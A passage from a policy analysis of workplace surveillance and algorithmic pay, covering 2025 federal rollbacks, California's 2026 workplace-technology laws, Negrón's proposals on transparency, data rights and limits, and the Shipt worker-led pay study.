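Negrón and Nguyen hoped that agencies would use existing civil rights law against harmful monitoring, by checking its effects on people whom the Americans with Disabilities Act and the Civil Rights Act of 1964 protect. For a while agencies moved that way. Then, in 2025, the Trump administration reversed course:

- In January, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission took down its guidance on AI and discrimination.
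- In February, the NLRB's acting general counsel withdrew a 2022 memo that had urged the Board to treat some intrusive monitoring as a violation of the right to organize.
- In May, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau withdrew a notice that employers who buy worker scores from outside companies may have to follow the rules for credit reports, including getting the worker's consent.

The statutes behind these documents didn't change, and workers can still sue under most of them. An April 2025 executive order may matter more, because it told agencies to give low priority to cases about discriminatory effects rather than intent. Those cases are the most likely to catch a hiring or rating system that discriminates without being designed to.

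### California's four laws of 2026

By contrast, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed four laws on workplace technology on September 30, 2026, all sponsored by the California Federation of Labor Unions (2026).

- **SB 947** starts on July 1, 2027. It bars employers from relying solely on an automated system to discipline or fire someone. An employer that relies on one "primarily" must have a person corroborate the result, notify the employee in writing and, on request, describe the employee's data that the system used. The full text appears in GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026), on a bill-tracking site.
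- **AB 1883** bans AI monitoring tools that infer employees' emotions or collect data from their nervous systems, as the text in GovBuddy's *AB 1883* (2026) shows.
- **AB 1331** bars employers from using surveillance tools to monitor employees in workplace bathrooms. Employees can usually leave tracking devices outside, but GovBuddy's *AB 1331* (2026) lists exceptions, including some ID badges.
- **SB 951** adds to the 60 days' notice that employers already owe before a mass layoff. If AI or other automation is a substantial cause, the notice must include how many jobs it replaces, which tasks it will do and what kind of system it is. It applies to sites with 75 or more workers, according to GovBuddy's *SB 951* (2026).

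The last three have no special start date. California laws normally take effect the following January 1, according to the law firm Wiley's *California Closes Legislative Session with Significant AI and Privacy Developments*, so these three would take effect in 2027.

The laws do the most to address the size gap. SB 947, AB 1883 and AB 1331 regulate employers of any size, so an employer can't escape them by buying from a small vendor. They add to two sets of 2025 state regulations on automated decisions, one on privacy and one on employment discrimination. MultiState's *California's Newsom Signs 8 AI Bills and Vetoes 3 Others* describes both sets.

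They do almost nothing about misclassification. Drafts of SB 947 covered "workers" and "deactivation", the gig companies' word for cutting off someone's account, but legislators changed "workers" to "employees" and removed most references to deactivation, according to the version history in CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026). In 2025, Newsom vetoed SB 7, a broader bill that also dealt with pay and hiring and, according to Farella Braun + Martel's *California 2026 Employment Law Update*, included independent contractors. Cardman (2025), in *California Passes a Bunch of New Employment Laws*, quotes Newsom's objection that SB 7 imposed "unfocused notification requirements" even for "the most innocuous tools". SB 947 doesn't cover pay, so it wouldn't stop a change like Shipt's.

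The human check in SB 947 is also weaker than it sounds, because the reviewer can corroborate a system's output with the same data the system used. If a scanner wrongly records that Rina was idle, a manager could use the scanner's log to corroborate that record. The Teamsters' contract with UPS is stricter, since it doesn't accept tracking data alone. AB 1331 has a similar weakness, since employers can still record when someone enters and leaves a bathroom, and therefore how long they were there. However, a separate California law, in force since 2022, bars large warehouses from imposing quotas that keep workers from using the bathroom.

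Tools that predict union activity are mostly unregulated too. An April draft of AB 1883 would have barred AI tools from inferring that workers were engaging in legally protected activity, according to a California State Assembly analysis, but the final law doesn't. SB 947 forbids employers to predict that someone will exercise a legal right *and* punish them for it. A heatmap like the one Amazon made for Whole Foods stores would probably be legal, as long as no worker was punished because of it.

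Enforcement may be the weakest part. Penalties are generally $500 per violation, though the law firm Barnes & Thornburg's *California Passes AB 1883 Targeting AI Workplace Surveillance* (2026) warns that these could add up if officials count each employee or use separately. Legislators removed workers' right to sue from SB 947, and the California Hospital Association's *Bill Tracker* reports the same for AB 1883. Enforcement therefore falls to public prosecutors and the state labor commissioner, whose office had a backlog of about 47,000 wage claims in 2023. But once someone proves that an automated system played a part in a firing, SB 947 makes the employer show that it followed the rules or didn't primarily rely on the system.

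None of the four laws gives workers a say in whether an employer adopts a tool. Liz Shuler, president of the national union federation AFL-CIO, said in the California Federation of Labor Unions' announcement that there was "still a long way to go" on this. SB 947 may help unions indirectly by giving them something to trade in bargaining, since a union contract can waive the law if it provides its own protection from algorithmic management.

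### State rules and federal preemption

The California Chamber of Commerce, which represents employers, opposed SB 947 and SB 951 because of compliance costs and potential penalties, according to Xinhua's *California governor signs laws to protect workers from AI risks* (2026). The California Farm Bureau's *Legislature Passes Workplace Technology Restraints, Tech Displacement Notice Bills* (2026) adds that SB 947 regulates "low-risk" uses.

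Under state-by-state rules, a company with staff in 30 states may have to work with 30 definitions of an automated system, and large companies can afford the lawyers more easily than small ones. State laws also don't resolve Negrón's complaint about geography, because Rina would gain some protection in California but none in Nevada.

These are good reasons for a national law, but they don't justify canceling state laws before there is one. In 2025 the House passed a ten-year ban on enforcing most state AI laws, with no federal worker protections to replace them, and the Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1. Federal minimum wage law is a better model because it sets a floor and lets states go higher.

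President Trump tried another route in December 2025. His executive order told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and asked for a legislative proposal to override them. The order said the proposal should spare some kinds of state law, such as child safety rules, but it didn't list workplace protections. An executive order can't strike down a state law by itself, and California passed its four laws nine months later.

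The 1935 labor act may be a bigger legal threat to SB 947 than Trump's order is. Courts generally don't let states regulate conduct that the act already protects or forbids, and it clearly forbids punishing workers for organizing. A judge could therefore strike down SB 947's ban on predicting and punishing union activity, at least for workers the act covers. The rest of the law would probably survive, because the legislature wrote it so that each part can stand alone.

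## Transparency, data rights and limits on monitoring

Negrón makes three kinds of demand about workplace software. Transparency means telling workers and regulators what a system collects and how it affects decisions. Data rights let workers see and correct the records, or restrict their use, sale and retention. Limits forbid a practice even if workers know about it and have agreed to it. For example, an employer that sets pay partly by where people live could disclose this and let employees correct a wrong address, but only a limit would require it to stop using location to set pay.

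| Demand | What Negrón asks for | Of whom |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency | Clear policies on privacy and data sharing; plain notice when software affects pay or hours; reports on how companies treat workers | Vendors, employers, investors |
| Data rights | Consent, access and limits on purpose; stated retention periods; fast correction of pay records | Congress, states, vendors, employers |
| Limits | A ban on setting pay with personal data unrelated to the job | State legislatures |

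Negrón proposed the ban in June 2026. Her 2021 report concentrates on transparency and data rights. It also lists a federal bill for a moratorium on facial recognition, but that bill targeted government agencies and wouldn't have stopped a supermarket from scanning its cashiers' faces.

### The 2023 White House comment

In May 2023, the White House science office asked the public how employers use automated tools to monitor and manage workers. Coworker's *Response to the White House OSTP's Request for Information*, which Negrón signed, describes software that turns workers' behavior into predictions. Veriato Cerebral, for example, monitors chats, emails, web use and file transfers and gives each worker a risk score that it updates daily. According to the comment, employers can adjust such systems to look for whatever worries them, including lateness, violence and organizing.

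Other products track workers' moods or bodies. Aware collects data on employees' sentiment, which its vendor presents as a way of listening to them. Invisible AI uses cameras to follow assembly workers' movements. Teleperformance has a webcam system that recognizes a remote worker's face and flags an "unknown person" at the desk.

Much of this comes from vendors' own descriptions, and Coworker admits several times that it doesn't know what data a product uses. It also lists a company called Workhuman under "physiological biometrics", although the features it describes predict motivation and mood and don't measure the body. So the comment is weak evidence of what employers actually do, but the unanswered questions support its first request. It asks the science office to

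1. bring vendors together, jointly with labor regulators, so that they disclose more about what they collect and how they process it;
2. support research on how the tools, especially risk scores, affect groups that federal law protects from discrimination;
3. encourage algorithmic impact assessments, which are structured reviews of a system's likely harms before or during its use, and issue guidance so that vendors and employers have to get an outside evaluation.

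None of these requests gives workers a role in decisions. The meetings would be for vendors and agencies, and an outside evaluator could assess a product without talking to anyone who uses it. The omission is odd because the same comment criticizes one vendor, BioIntelliSense, for leaving it unclear how home health workers' concerns shape its product.

Coworker's requests are modest partly because they are addressed to the science office, which advises the president and can't make private employers bargain. Negrón also treats information as a step toward power. She argued in 2021 that workers who can recognize a harm are better able to report it. But Coworker could easily have asked the office to invite workers to the meetings.

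The value of an impact assessment depends on the rules behind it, and guidance alone can't normally require anyone to carry one out. New York City went further with a law that requires bias audits of automated hiring tools. In *Challenging Worker Datafication*, a Data & Society guide, Mateescu reports that civil rights groups criticized the law for leaving out age and disability and for giving applicants little useful information. When researchers from Cornell, Consumer Reports and Data & Society later checked 391 employers, they found published audits from only 18. The law lets employers decide whether it covers their tools, so the researchers couldn't tell how many of the others were breaking it.

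California's privacy agency voted 5 to 0 in July 2025 to adopt rules on risk assessments. EPIC's *Worker Privacy* describes the rules as weak.

### Consent, retention, sale and the police

In 2021, Negrón's first complaint about data was that Secure Store, the retail system that draws on criminal justice data, didn't seem to ask for workers' informed consent. Workers also appeared unable to see what data it held about them. She hedges because she was working from the vendor's technical information.

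Many vendors said they kept data in line with "applicable law" but rarely named the law. Employers must keep some records, such as payment history, but Negrón sees no need to keep others, such as a worker's temperature on a particular day or how fast they picked items. She wants vendors to name the laws they rely on and say how long they keep each kind of data.

Data can also change owners. In August 2021, Equifax, best known for credit reports, paid $1.8 billion for Appriss Insights, which collects jail and other criminal justice records. According to Coworker's comment to the White House, by 2023 Equifax had built those records into a platform that employers use to screen workers.

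Most companies in the database said they would give police access to workers' data. A few promised to fulfill only "lawful" requests, require a warrant or subpoena, or at least consider each request first. Most didn't say whether they would tell the worker, who can't challenge a request without knowing about it. The policies don't show how often police make these requests.

Data rights would help with each of these problems if workers could use them. Mateescu points out that workers seldom have the time or support to study an employer's data policies, which may be scattered across contracts, notices and terms of service. Rights that workers exercise individually also do little about harms to a group, such as a pay formula that lowers wages for hundreds of people.

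### The Shipt pay study

Shipt workers found a way to use their data together. Shipt used to pay $5 per order plus 7.5% of the order's value, so a worker who delivered $50 of groceries earned $8.75 before tips and could check the sum. In 2020 the company moved everyone to a formula it didn't publish. It said the new formula reflected effort, based on factors like the size of the order, the distance and the shopping time.

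Workers who suspected a pay cut sent organizers screenshots of their pay histories, and the organizers typed the figures into a spreadsheet. To speed this up, Dan Calacci, a doctoral student at MIT, built a text-message bot with the organizers. Workers sent their screenshots to the bot, which extracted the figures and sent a message to confirm them. After ten orders, workers could ask how their pay compared with what the old formula would have paid.

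Calacci and Pentland (2022), in *Bargaining With The Black-Box*, started with 5,684 orders from 201 workers. They removed likely misreadings, unusually large orders and anyone with fewer than ten orders, which left 5,271 orders from 140 workers. Because the old formula was public, they could calculate what it would have paid for each order:

change in pay = actual pay − ($5 + 0.075 × order value)

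If a worker got $11 for a $100 order, for instance, the old formula would have paid $12.50, so the worker lost $1.50.

Average pay rose by 57 cents an order. But about 41% of the workers earned less per order than they would have under the old formula, and half of those lost at least 10%. The same people tended to lose week after week, so random error is an unlikely explanation.

An earlier summary, Coworker's *Data Shows Shipt’s “Black-Box” Algorithm Reduces Pay of 40% of Workers* (2020), used a larger set of records from 213 workers and also found that 41% had lost pay, by an average of 11% per order. Coworker warned that things might be getting worse because more than 60% had earned less in the latest week, but one week of records is too little to establish a trend.

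The evidence is strong for the workers who took part, because it compares two formulas on the same orders. It can't show what share of all Shipt workers lost pay, so Coworker's headline should have said 40% of participants. Organizers recruited people through online forums and presented the bot as part of a campaign, so workers who thought they had lost money were probably more likely to join. According to Gizmodo, the 213 workers came from 140 metro areas, an average of fewer than two per area.

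The Shipt workers' complaint was that they had no way to check the new pay formula. Shipt said average pay had stayed about the same or risen slightly, and the study doesn't contradict that. A pay cut for some workers doesn't prove the formula unfair, since a formula that pays more for long drives may pay less for short ones.

Calacci and Pentland also estimate that 29% of participants worked at least one shift for less than their state's minimum wage, before tips. This estimate is rougher than the pay comparison because they counted all the time between a worker's first and last delivery of the day, including breaks, which makes hourly pay look lower, but didn't subtract expenses such as gas, which makes it look higher.

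The workers needed screenshots because Shipt's app couldn't export their records. British Uber drivers used their legal right to get their data. *Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It* (2025) analyzed 1.5 million trips by 258 drivers and found that pay fell and Uber's share of fares rose after the company introduced dynamic pricing. Those drivers were volunteers too, but the right of access gave the researchers hundreds of times as many records as the Shipt study had.

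Workers who get access to their data still need someone to analyze it. By 2022, no worker group had used the Shipt tool without researchers' help. *FairFare* (2025) describes a later tool that pooled trip data from Colorado ride-hail drivers to estimate how much of each fare the company kept. Organizers said the tool helped them win a 2024 state law that requires more disclosure.

### A worker who already knows

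Transparency is less help to Rina, the warehouse worker in Negrón and Nguyen's essay for the Stanford Social Innovation Review, because she already knows how closely her employer times her. At 1,800 items an hour, she has two seconds for each. She chooses where to store her lunch so that the walk doesn't use up her 30-minute break.

Another notice about the scanners would tell a warehouse worker little. She would learn more from being told how much time off task leads to a warning and who else gets the data. If she could see her own log, she could also challenge an entry that recorded a conveyor belt delay as her fault. But even an accurate log would count a bathroom trip against her, and she can't refuse the scanners without risking her job.

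Disclosure helps more when workers have a choice. Negrón and Nguyen describe a Walmart inventory app that employees were asked to install on their own phones. It needed constant access to the camera and location and kept sharing information after work, but employees who knew this could turn it off.

Rina needs limits on what managers can do with scan data. Banning scanning would be impractical because a warehouse has to track its packages, but rules could stop managers from counting bathroom trips and belt slowdowns as idle time and make them delete individual speed records quickly. Rules could also require evidence beyond tracking data before managers discipline anyone, as the Teamsters' contract with UPS does.

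California's warehouse law protects bathroom breaks and requires employers to describe their quotas in writing. In 2024 the state fined Amazon $5.9 million for failing to provide those descriptions at two warehouses. Amazon disputed the fines and said it had no fixed quotas, and denials like this make a disclosure rule hard to enforce.

The California law doesn't set a maximum speed, so 1,800 items an hour could be legal if it left time for breaks and met safety rules. The National Employment Law Project, a workers' rights nonprofit, argues in *When Bossware Manages Workers* (2025) that lawmakers should strengthen basic protections on safety, pay, scheduling and overwork while they regulate the software. A safety standard could limit Rina's pace whether a scanner or a supervisor with a stopwatch measured it. Negrón and Nguyen ask employers to vet their technology and regulators to protect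 workers, but they don't say what pace is too fast. Without a legal maximum, Rina would need bargaining power to change her required pace.

### When software sets pay

Negrón's most detailed proposals are in the Federation of American Scientists' *From Surveillance Pay to Fair Wages* (2026), a memo she wrote alone and addressed mainly to state governments. She explains that employers rarely use a single program to set wages. A time clock or monitoring tool records what someone does, payroll software combines this with other data, and a rule then changes the person's hours, bonus or pay. The rule can be as simple as an automatic meal-break deduction, which may take half an hour's pay from a nurse who worked through lunch.

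Negrón wants states to ban employers from setting pay with data unrelated to the job. The ban would cover health inferences, home addresses, off-duty behavior and scores from data brokers. It would protect contractors whose pay an algorithm sets, and workers could sue. Employers could still pay more for seniority, skills, night shifts and "transparent performance metrics tied to job duties".

She also wants employers to keep a "decision trail", a log of each change to someone's hours or pay, with the rule and data behind it. If the records were missing, a worker's reasonable account would stand unless the employer could disprove it. Workers would get notice, an explanation of each automated change, access to their time and pay records, and corrections by a set deadline, with human review.

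These proposals go further toward worker power than the 2023 comment. Unions could write contracts that make a new vendor or pay rule trigger bargaining, and would get reports on patterns such as the share of shifts with automatic deductions. Workers without a union could complain, ask for corrections and sue, but would have no say over the rules.

The ban might not have stopped Shipt's new formula, since the factors the company named all relate to the job. The explanations would have helped more, because workers could have seen why an order paid less. The memo is ambiguous about a bonus based on Rina's scanner speed. It bars employers from using "surveillance-derived data" to set an individual's pay but allows transparent performance metrics. Her speed would be both, so legislators would have to decide whether to allow the bonus.

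Negrón acknowledges that the best evidence of algorithmic pay-setting comes from gig work, and calls the practice's spread to traditional workplaces a growing concern. The Washington Center for Equitable Growth's *How artificial intelligence uncouples hard work from fair wages* describes an audit of 500 vendors that suggests employers in health care, customer service, logistics and retail now use algorithmic pay-setting systems. Like Negrón's database, the audit can't show how many paychecks the vendors' products affect.

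In *On Algorithmic Wage Discrimination*, the legal scholar Veena Dubal argues for a restriction that workers can't waive. As Mateescu explains Dubal's reasoning, a company with enough data can experiment with paying each person as little as they will tolerate, and more accurate data doesn't solve that. Such a restriction would also protect people who need a job badly enough to agree to any terms.

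### Trade secrets, costs and unread notices

Vendors have reasons to keep their methods private, and Coworker's White House comment attributes some of the secrecy to competition between established and newer firms. Negrón proposes telling workers which rule changed their pay and what data it used, and giving the full logs to regulators. She doesn't ask vendors to publish their code. Her proposal works well for a meal-break deduction but is harder to apply to a machine-learning model that combines hundreds of factors, because there may be no readable rule to give. In practice, it might stop employers from using such models to set pay, which would be a much bigger step than disclosure.

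Cost is a stronger objection for small firms. A restaurant with ten employees can't reconstruct the history of its payroll vendor's software, yet it could lose a wage claim because the vendor kept poor logs. Negrón would extend the record-keeping duty to vendors "where appropriate", and for small employers that seems essential. She also argues that a single standard can save money. By her account, the cost of running separate systems was a major reason Microsoft extended European privacy rights to all its users in 2018. But Microsoft's experience is weak evidence that a startup with no legal department would save money too.

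To address the problem of unread notices, Negrón would still require a general notice but also have workers get an explanation when an automated rule changes their pay or schedule. People are probably more likely to read a message about a smaller paycheck than a privacy policy they receive on their first day.

### Monitoring that protects workers

Some monitoring is good for workers. The Center for Data Innovation's *How Data-Rich Workplaces Can Improve Worker Safety, Health, and Experience* (2025) argues that critics' focus on surveillance slows useful technology and encourages unproductive regulation. The think tank wants more research and faster adoption, along with worker protections. Coworker's White House comment is open to this criticism. It calls VoxelAI, which uses security cameras to spot hazards in warehouses and factories, "highly intrusive" but does not address whether it prevents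 injuries.

GAO, which investigates for Congress, interviewed 11 trade, advocacy and research organizations and reviewed studies of how monitoring affects workers. It concluded that monitoring can improve safety but that the benefits depend on how employers use it, according to Biometric Update's *Digital surveillance tools are reshaping workplace privacy, GAO warns*. Without transparency and safeguards, monitoring can increase stress and lead to unfair decisions.

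The case for monitoring as a way to improve performance is weaker. The psychologist Cornelius König reviewed the research in 2025 and found little evidence that electronic monitoring improves performance, according to Knowable Magazine's *Your boss is watching you* (2026). A 2022 meta-analysis of 94 samples by Ravid and colleagues found that monitoring had almost no relationship with performance (a correlation of −0.01) and a small one with stress (0.11). Workers had better attitudes where monitoring was more transparent and less invasive. These are averages across very different tools, and correlations can't prove that transparency caused the better attitudes.

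Even a small effect on stress would matter because monitoring is so common. In a survey of nearly 1,300 US workers by the Washington Center for Equitable Growth (2024), more than two-thirds reported some form of monitoring.

Negrón wants federal privacy law to limit the purposes for which employers can use data, and such limits could preserve the safety benefits of monitoring. A camera could warn a forklift driver about a pedestrian without the near miss counting toward a score that determines the driver's raise. A complete ban on using safety data for discipline would go too far, since an employer needs to act if the same driver keeps speeding through a crowded aisle. The employer could do so after a supervisor had checked the footage and heard the driver's side.
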